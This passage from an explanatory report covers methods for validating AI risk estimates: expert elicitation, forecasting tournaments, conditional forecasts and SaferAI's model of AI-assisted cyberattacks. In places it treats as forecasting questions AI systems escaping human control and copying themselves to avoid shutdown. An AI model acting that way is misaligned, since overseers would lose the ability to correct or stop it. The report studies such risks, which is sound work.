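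The specialists also judged how the processes were linked, because a warmer ocean could speed up ice loss in several places at once. Including these links raised the estimates by about 15 percent. Leaving them out would have been the same mistake as assuming that a reactor's pumps fail independently.

How the analyst combines the experts' answers can matter a great deal. Two other researchers reanalysed an earlier ice-sheet panel's answers by averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their probability distributions. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) defended the original method in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. Averaging percentiles hides disagreement, as in the COVID-19 projections. Colson and Cooke report that the resulting ranges failed an accuracy test at the 5 percent level in 18 of the 33 studies. But in the earlier ice-sheet panel, which is one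 of those 33 studies, performance weights did slightly worse than a plain average on held-out questions.

When experts give only three values per question, the analyst also has to choose the shape of the curve between and beyond them. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* compared three shapes in projections for Antarctica and found that the results depended considerably on the choice, especially for extreme outcomes.

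The IPCC's 2021 report kept Bamber's elicitation out of its main sea-level projections. It used the results in a separate low-confidence projection, along with a computer model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. For the very high emissions path SSP5-8.5, the main projection's likely range for 2100 ended at about 1 metre. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives 1.61 metres for the same percentile when the low-confidence processes are included. A city can therefore use the main range to plan a beach promenade and the higher figure to plan a nuclear plant on the coast. A single range would have hidden how much of the upper end came from judgment.

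### Does skill on the test carry over?

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on questions whose answers are unknown. Colson and Cooke could test only whether skill carries over from some questions with known answers to others in the same study. They acknowledge that researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions they really care about.

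Some evidence suggests that the scores measure real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored better than their students on technical questions. But an ice specialist who knows last year's melting to within a few percent may have no special insight into how an ice sheet would behave under 5°C of warming, because the specialist's knowledge comes from ice that behaved differently.

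The problem is worse for AI. An analyst could ask experts how many tasks on a particular test the next AI system will solve, and check their answers within months. A good answer requires knowledge of tests and training methods. Estimating the chance that an AI system will escape human control also requires judging how future systems will pursue goals and how governments will respond, and calibration questions like this one don't test those judgments.

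Analysts can narrow the gap by breaking the target into parts and choosing calibration questions close to each one. If one part is the chance that staff shut down a misbehaving agent in time, a good question might be how long they took in a recent drill. Analysts can also include questions whose answers will be known after one, three and five years, then check whether the people who did best on the shorter ones also do best on the longer ones. If they don't, analysts have little reason to give those people's forecasts for 2050 more weight.

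Sometimes every expert on the panel fails the test. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts with complete answers scored below 0.001, but the standard method still gave one of them 98 percent of the weight. That expert was only the best of a group that had all failed, so a user who saw only the combined answer would have trusted it far too much.

### Why very small probabilities are hard to elicit

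Experts tend to estimate very small probabilities by picking a round number that sounds small. They do this because nobody has a feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, whereas most people know from experience what a 30 percent chance of rain feels like.

Calibration questions can't correct this. Ten questions barely test the 5 percent values and provide no evidence about a 1-in-1,000 event. As with the quiet years, a tester would need about 3,000 independent cases with no occurrence to rule out a higher chance. An expert can therefore have an excellent calibration score and still be wrong about catastrophes by a factor of 100.

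The method of combining the experts' estimates also matters much more when probabilities are small. If 99 experts say 1 in 1,000,000 and one says 10 percent, the median is 1 in 1,000,000 but the average is about 1 in 1,000. The average depends almost entirely on one person, who might be the only one to have noticed the danger or might have misread the question.

The form of a question can affect an expert's answer more than the expert's knowledge does. In a survey connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, members of the public who answered in percentages put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a few percent. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" with examples of rare events for comparison, gave a median below 1 in 1,000,000. The percentage format probably raised the first group's estimates, because anything below 1 percent takes a decimal point, and the examples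 may have lowered the second group's.

People also tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see, as Fox and Clemen showed in 2005. If a form lists "no disaster" and "disaster", someone who knows nothing will lean towards 50 percent for disaster. If it lists "no disaster", "flood", "fire" and "earthquake", the same person will lean towards a total of 75 percent for the three disasters. An analyst can check for this by giving half the panel a form with different categories. If the two halves give very different answers, those answers mostly reflect the categories on the form.

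### What 272 experts think about AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each rater divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

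A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something like a worldwide collapse of democracy. This definition is so wide that it could cover both human extinction and a single hurricane, since Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year.

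Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The table shows the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
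| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far that average might be from the truth. They overlap heavily, so the order within the top five could easily be different.

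We can't add these numbers up. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If one event would set off all the risks in the table, the chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the table's highest figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

Some features of the study may have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and each of them rated the risks they work on. The form may also have contributed, because someone who spread 100 points evenly over its five levels would give catastrophe 20 percent, close to the highest answers. The experts may not have answered that way, but a version of the form with three ordinary levels and one catastrophic one would have helped to find out.

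Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, and note that their experts have no record of accurate forecasting. The study had no calibration questions, so nobody can tell which of the 272 experts deserve more weight. They also report that the average answers were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This offers some support, but a difference that large could mean a risk of 20 percent instead of 2 percent.

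The experts agreed most about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. For many risks, at least 90 percent of ratings of a group's vulnerability were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about the probabilities of the catastrophes, which a risk model needs.

Even strong agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy. Experts may converge because someone made a good argument, or because they all saw the same chart of the group's answers. To find out which, an analyst could show half the panel only the arguments and the other half only the chart. If the half that saw the chart converged just as much, the agreement would mostly come from copying.

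The study is still useful for deciding what to investigate. Even if the top figure is ten times too high, a 2 percent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion, which would justify a lot of research into whether the experts are right.

### Stating belief and ignorance separately

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that asking experts for a single probability is part of the problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), he proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one, and treating the remainder as ignorance.

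His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

- **Belief** counts only the sides that you know have a star, which gives 1/6, or 17 percent.
- **Plausibility** counts every side that could have one, including the three you haven't seen. This gives 4/6, or 67 percent.
- **Probability** needs an assumption about the unseen sides. If they resemble the ones you have seen, the answer is 1/3, or 33 percent. If each of them is as likely to have a star as not, it is 42 percent.

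The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides you haven't seen. Looking at one more side would shrink it to 2/6, whatever was on that side. You would learn much less from rolling the die once.

The same probability can describe very different states of knowledge. Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to one. The probability is then the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

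| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert in the first row has studied the matter and thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in four, while an expert in the second row knows almost nothing about it. A decision-maker who hears "25 percent" from both can't tell them apart, and might fund safeguards when more research would help more. Separate answers also show what people disagree about. Lohn points out that a sceptic at 0.1 percent and a worried expert at 25 percent could have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they see against it.

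The decision-maker loses a clear rule for acting. Suppose a star would cost a company $60 million, and insurance against it costs $15 million. The expected loss is $10 million if the company uses belief, $20 million if it uses a probability of 1/3, and $40 million if it uses plausibility. It should refuse the insurance in the first case and buy it in the other two. Somebody has to decide how cautious to be about the unseen sides, which is close to choosing a probability.

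Combining experts' judgments also becomes harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they don't know how to assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent, their combined belief is 32 percent, because both have evidence for a catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, the combined belief falls to 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula. An analyst who guesses what the experts meant can therefore change the result roughly tenfold. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of formula can produce strange results and that no formula is always best.

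A validator also loses the ability to check the answers, because someone who gives a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent can hardly be wrong. Lohn considers better communication more important than accuracy, but he recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities too. That seems right, because a validator can score the probability later and use the belief and plausibility to decide what to study first. In the Delphi study, for instance, asking for belief and plausibility as well would have shown whether the 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities came mostly from evidence or from ignorance.

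## Eighth step: score the forecasts that have come due

A validator can score a probability once the outcome is known, which for AI catastrophe by 2100 would take most of a century. Researchers therefore score people on questions that resolve sooner and hope the results show whose distant forecasts to trust, much as Cooke's test questions do for experts. The largest attempt began in 2022, and some of its questions now have answers.

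### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The other 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good reasoning.

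One question asked for the chance that AI would cause more than 10 percent of humanity to die within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of debate, although the organisers had rewarded people for sharing their best arguments.

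### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Nobody in 2022 could reward a forecaster for being right about 2100, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The tournament used it for every question beyond 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. The organisers rewarded the participants whose predictions of the others' forecasts were closest.

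Suppose a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent and predicts medians of 10 percent for the experts and 3 percent for the superforecasters. The real medians were 12 and 2.13 percent, so the participant missed by about 2 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The participant's own 15 percent estimate doesn't affect the score. The hope is that predicting what careful people will conclude makes participants work through the same evidence, and so get better at judging the risk too.

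In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for experts, though the expert figure comes from only five people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gave this pattern as one reason to trust the superforecasters. It also cited signs that the most worried participants were too pessimistic in general, and limited evidence from earlier studies in which superforecasters had done better than specialists.

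But a reciprocal score measures how well someone predicts the group's forecasts. If the whole group is wrong, the highest score goes to whoever best predicts its error. Hadshar reports that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but that the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may have known what their colleagues would say.

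### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored them and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

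The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will be right until a catastrophe happens, so its success on these questions is no reason to use it for AI risk.

Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts were closer on AI and further off on climate. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, so how insightful or naive they seem depends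 on whether the field speeds up.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, which pulls correlations towards zero, so a modest link could still exist. But the tournament does not support the claim that better forecasters are more worried about long-run risk, or less.

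AI forecasters now raise the same problem. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, and in September the institute began to publish AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median probability that four leading systems gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6 percent, with individual answers from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. As Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers still need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on less ordinary questions. Until they do, an AI system's estimate of 6 percent is no better supported by its track record than a superforecaster's estimate of 2 percent.

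### How strongly do the AI questions favour the experts?

Four of the resolved questions were about AI milestones. Dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio, like the one used to compare two models of annual risk.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
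| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began undecided would then be more than 98 percent confident in the experts. But all four results came about mainly because language models improved much faster than almost anyone expected. A forecaster who missed that would get all four questions wrong.

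Suppose instead that AI could win a gold medal only if it also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four results would then equal the chance of the medal, which the experts put at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. The combined ratio would be 3.7 to 1, and our undecided reader would be 79 percent confident in the experts, a mild preference. The correct ratio lies between the two calculations, probably much nearer the second.

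Even this mild preference is only about the speed of AI progress. It doesn't show that the experts are right about disaster, because two people can agree that AI will soon outperform mathematicians and disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

The tournament offers some evidence on how far the two beliefs are connected. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with the same people's tournament forecasts:

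| Extinction by 2100 | Tournament forecast | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The groups disagreed about more than how soon AGI would arrive, because assuming it would arrive by 2070 still left a large gap between their answers. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times as high after it. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate to about 1 percent, a big increase but still only half of the experts' original estimate.

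### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

The tournament's forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so newer forecasts are needed to check whether people have learned since. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared more recent forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

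| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

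The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd traces the errors in his forecasts to two causes. First, in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun the year before would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20, so someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points each interval will soon be far too low.

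This evidence leans somewhat towards underestimates because of when Todd collected it. A forecast of 3 hours for December 2026 can prove too low in April, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may still turn out too high. The misses on mathematics and programming are too large for this bias to explain away.

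Forecasters who were badly wrong about what AI systems would be able to do have so far been right about one part of AI's wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. A risk model has to include both kinds of forecast, covering what AI systems will be able to do and what will then happen in the world.

Company leaders also had the advantage of seeing systems that their companies had not yet released. That is a good reason to listen to them about the next 18 months, but it is little evidence that they can judge 2050 well.

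### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

A forecaster who is uncertain about speed can give a separate answer for each speed. The institute uses this approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

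The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts from May and June 2026, again for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. The last row comes from the institute's September post.

| AI catastrophe by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption about speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

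A validator can check whether these answers fit together without waiting for any outcome. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier survey gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for a moderate scenario in between. If m is the risk by 2050 under moderate progress, then

0.23 × 5% + 0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × m = 2%

This gives m of about 1.2 percent, which lies between the slow and rapid figures, as it should. The same calculation gives sensible answers for 2030 and 2100. This check is rough because medians from different surveys don't have to add up. The panel also had only three scenarios to choose from, so the 23 percent may be the chance that the rapid scenario comes closest, not that everything in it comes true.

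The choice of panel may matter as much as the assumption about speed. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12 percent for 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress, which is higher than the LEAP experts' figure for rapid progress. The LEAP experts were less worried even though AI had improved much faster than expected between the two surveys. The two panels were made up of different people, so we can't say that anyone changed their mind.

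Conditional forecasts let a validator score the response separately from the input, as Howerton and colleagues did for COVID-19. In 2030 a validator can judge which scenario came closest and score only the forecasts that assumed it. The catastrophe figures will still be almost untestable, since a world without a catastrophe by 2030 is what we should expect at either 0.08 or 1 percent. The panel's forecasts of smaller harms are more useful. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the experts' medians for later years were:

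| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Suppose AI progress is rapid but losses in 2031 are only $46 billion. The experts would then have been wrong about how much fraud and theft increase as AI improves, and a modeller who used their assumption should revise it. If progress is slow and losses are $46 billion, their forecast for slow progress was right, even if they had expected rapid progress.

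Nobody can score the forecasts for the scenario that doesn't happen. Comparing two scenarios also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put it at 62 percent and superforecasters at 70 percent. Both groups said that if it happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. That implies a chance of about 16 percent by 2031 for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters, so an answer could come within a few years. Since the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts on this question, the old disagreement may be mostly about whether a harmful event would grow into one that kills hundreds of millions of people.

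### Looking for early indicators

People who disagree about 2100 could also look for an event in the next few years that would bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, in a project published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median worried expert at 25 percent.

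The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' estimate had moved only to 0.12 percent and the worried experts' only to 20 percent. Several of the worried experts said they had lowered theirs because governments and the public had started to pay attention to AI, so the debate caused little of even this small change.

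Their main task was to find indicators, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. An indicator is valuable if it could plausibly go either way and the answer would matter. To measure this, we can start with how uncertain someone is about an event with probability p:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is zero when p is 0 or 100 percent and highest, at 1, when p is 50 percent. An indicator's value is the share of this uncertainty that the person expects its answer to remove.

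The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. This person thinks the indicator has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, they will lower their estimate of the risk to 6.2 percent, and otherwise they will raise it to 29.7 percent.

- Their uncertainty now is 0.811.
- Their expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769.
- The indicator removes 0.042 of 0.811, or about 5 percent.

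For at least half the participants in each group, the best indicator they found removed 5 to 10 percent of their uncertainty, where removing 100 percent would mean knowing for certain what would happen by 2100.

An indicator can be valuable to both sides without bringing them together, so the institute also calculated how far apart two people would expect to be after each answer. One of the best indicators by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5 percent.

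The sceptics' low estimates partly explain why the figure is so small. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

The two sides would agree on what each answer to an ideal indicator meant for the risk, and disagree only about which answer was coming. Suppose they both think catastrophe has a 50 percent chance if AI systems are copying themselves freely by 2030, and a 0.5 percent chance if they aren't. Someone who gives the copying a 40 percent chance puts the overall risk at about 20 percent, while someone who gives it a 0.2 percent chance puts the risk at 0.6 percent. Once the answer was known, both would give the same estimate. The project considered about 250 ideas and found nothing close to this.

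Sceptics and worried experts largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88 percent. The two sides disagreed about what such systems would do and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted real demonstrations of danger. The worried experts started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

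This helps explain why the forecasts that have come due settle so little. One of the project's candidate indicators was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic had estimated that the risk of catastrophe would be 0.12 percent if it did and 0.10 percent if it didn't. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. By the sceptics' own estimates, that should barely change their minds about catastrophe, however much it surprised them.

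Better indicators are possible, but finding them takes a lot of work. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answer to each question. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The factor of nine is very rough, because only eight people made these hard judgments, and they made them quickly.

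The most informative question, which removed about 6 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, was whether by 2050 AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. A validator could learn a lot from the answer, but too late to prevent the deaths. The next most informative questions were about earlier harms, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for more than a year by 2030. Modellers can write down now how much each such event would change their estimates, so that they can't decide afterwards that they had expected it all along.

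## A worked case: validating a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published one of the few AI risk models detailed enough to put through the checks described so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build such a model, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the approach as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. A bank supervisor would probably consider the work half done, because SaferAI has examined the models' design and inputs but has not yet compared their outputs with real attacks.

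### How SaferAI builds a risk model

The method has six steps.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations. They range from an amateur who alters invoices to a national spy agency that steals missile designs.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage from each success. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
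3. **Estimate a baseline without AI**, using incident reports, police data and figures from security companies.
4. **Choose an indicator of AI ability.** SaferAI used two tests, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that people had earned rewards for finding.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts say what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
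6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges and calculates the yearly loss, which produces a distribution of possible losses.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached made the uplift estimates for one scenario. In it, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through its public-facing software, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, which has two rounds. In each round, every expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. SaferAI did not have the resources to repeat this for every scenario, so an AI system made the uplift estimates for the other eight.

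### A small version with invented numbers

Suppose 50 attackers each attempt 4 attacks a year. Each attack has three steps, with success chances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and each successful attack costs its victim $2 million.

yearly loss = 50 × 4 × (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) × $2 million = $40 million

If AI multiplies the chance of success at each step by 1.3, the chances rise to 0.52, 0.65 and 0.65, and the loss rises to $88 million, or 2.2 times the baseline. If AI also multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack by 1.3, the loss would be $193 million, almost five times the baseline.

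Small mistakes grow in the same way. If the experts overestimate all three steps by a factor of 1.3, the model will overstate the loss by a factor of 2.2, even though each estimate looks reasonable. With ten steps, overestimating each by just 10 percent would overstate the loss by a factor of 2.6. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but experts who overrate AI at one step will probably overrate it at the others.

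SaferAI partly accounts for this by using one expert's estimates for every factor in each run. A pessimist's estimates are therefore not mixed with an optimist's, and the results show how far pessimists and optimists differ, but they don't reveal an error that all nine experts share.

### What the nine models estimate

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raise the expected yearly loss above the baseline. The largest relative increase is for phishing by amateurs, because AI can already research victims and write convincing emails. Expected losses rise further if attackers have an AI system that can solve every problem in the two tests. The estimated risk falls in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but part of that fall seems to be an error.

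The model's estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, the baseline chances of success are 60 percent for getting in, 50 percent for running malicious code, 70 percent for gaining administrator rights, 65 percent for moving through the network, 80 percent for encrypting the data and about 30 percent for getting paid. Multiplying these gives about a 3 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. But SaferAI's range is 20 to 90 percent for running malicious code and 25 to 90 percent for gaining administrator rights. If both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the chance of passing just those two steps could be as low as 5 percent or as high as 81 percent, with a best guess of 35 percent.

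These ranges do not yet account for AI. The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, and a few very high possible losses pulled the mean of their distribution above its 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but think the models can help to set priorities. The models are therefore suited to ranking safeguards, the least demanding of the three uses of a risk model, but are far from adequate for certifying that a risk is below a limit.

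### Does the test score mean what the model assumes?

A validator can begin by checking the link between an AI system's test score and its assumed ability, because this requires only the published documents. The experts assumed an AI system that could solve a particular problem and every easier one, but a real system may solve a hard problem and fail an easier one.

SaferAI ranked 47 BountyBench problems by difficulty, largely by asking an AI system. The best system for which it had results had solved the problems ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To turn this into a single level, SaferAI added up the ranks, which gives 113, and looked for the longest run of ranks starting from 1 with a total no higher than that:

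1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The model therefore treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest problems, although the system had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. An attacker who needs a skill from one of the three harder problems would get more help than the model assumes, and one who needs a skill from the twelve unsolved easy problems would get less. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

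The human experts had estimates for only five of the problems, so SaferAI had to pick the hardest of those that ranked no higher than 14. The one it picked is ranked 13th in the report's text but 16th in one of its tables. If the table is right, SaferAI should have picked the next easiest of the five, which ranks third, and the report's human estimate of the risk from current AI is probably too high. A second person can find this kind of mistake in an afternoon if the modellers publish their working, as SaferAI did.

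### Expert review and the altered estimates

One expert reviewed each baseline model, and SaferAI usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. A reviewer can catch a number that conflicts with their experience, but is much less likely to notice a missing route of attack, because they start from a finished model. Murray and colleagues also warn that seeing the existing numbers may pull a reviewer's own estimates towards them.

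SaferAI tested one reviewer by changing three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them.

| Step | Original best guess | Altered to | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high too |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

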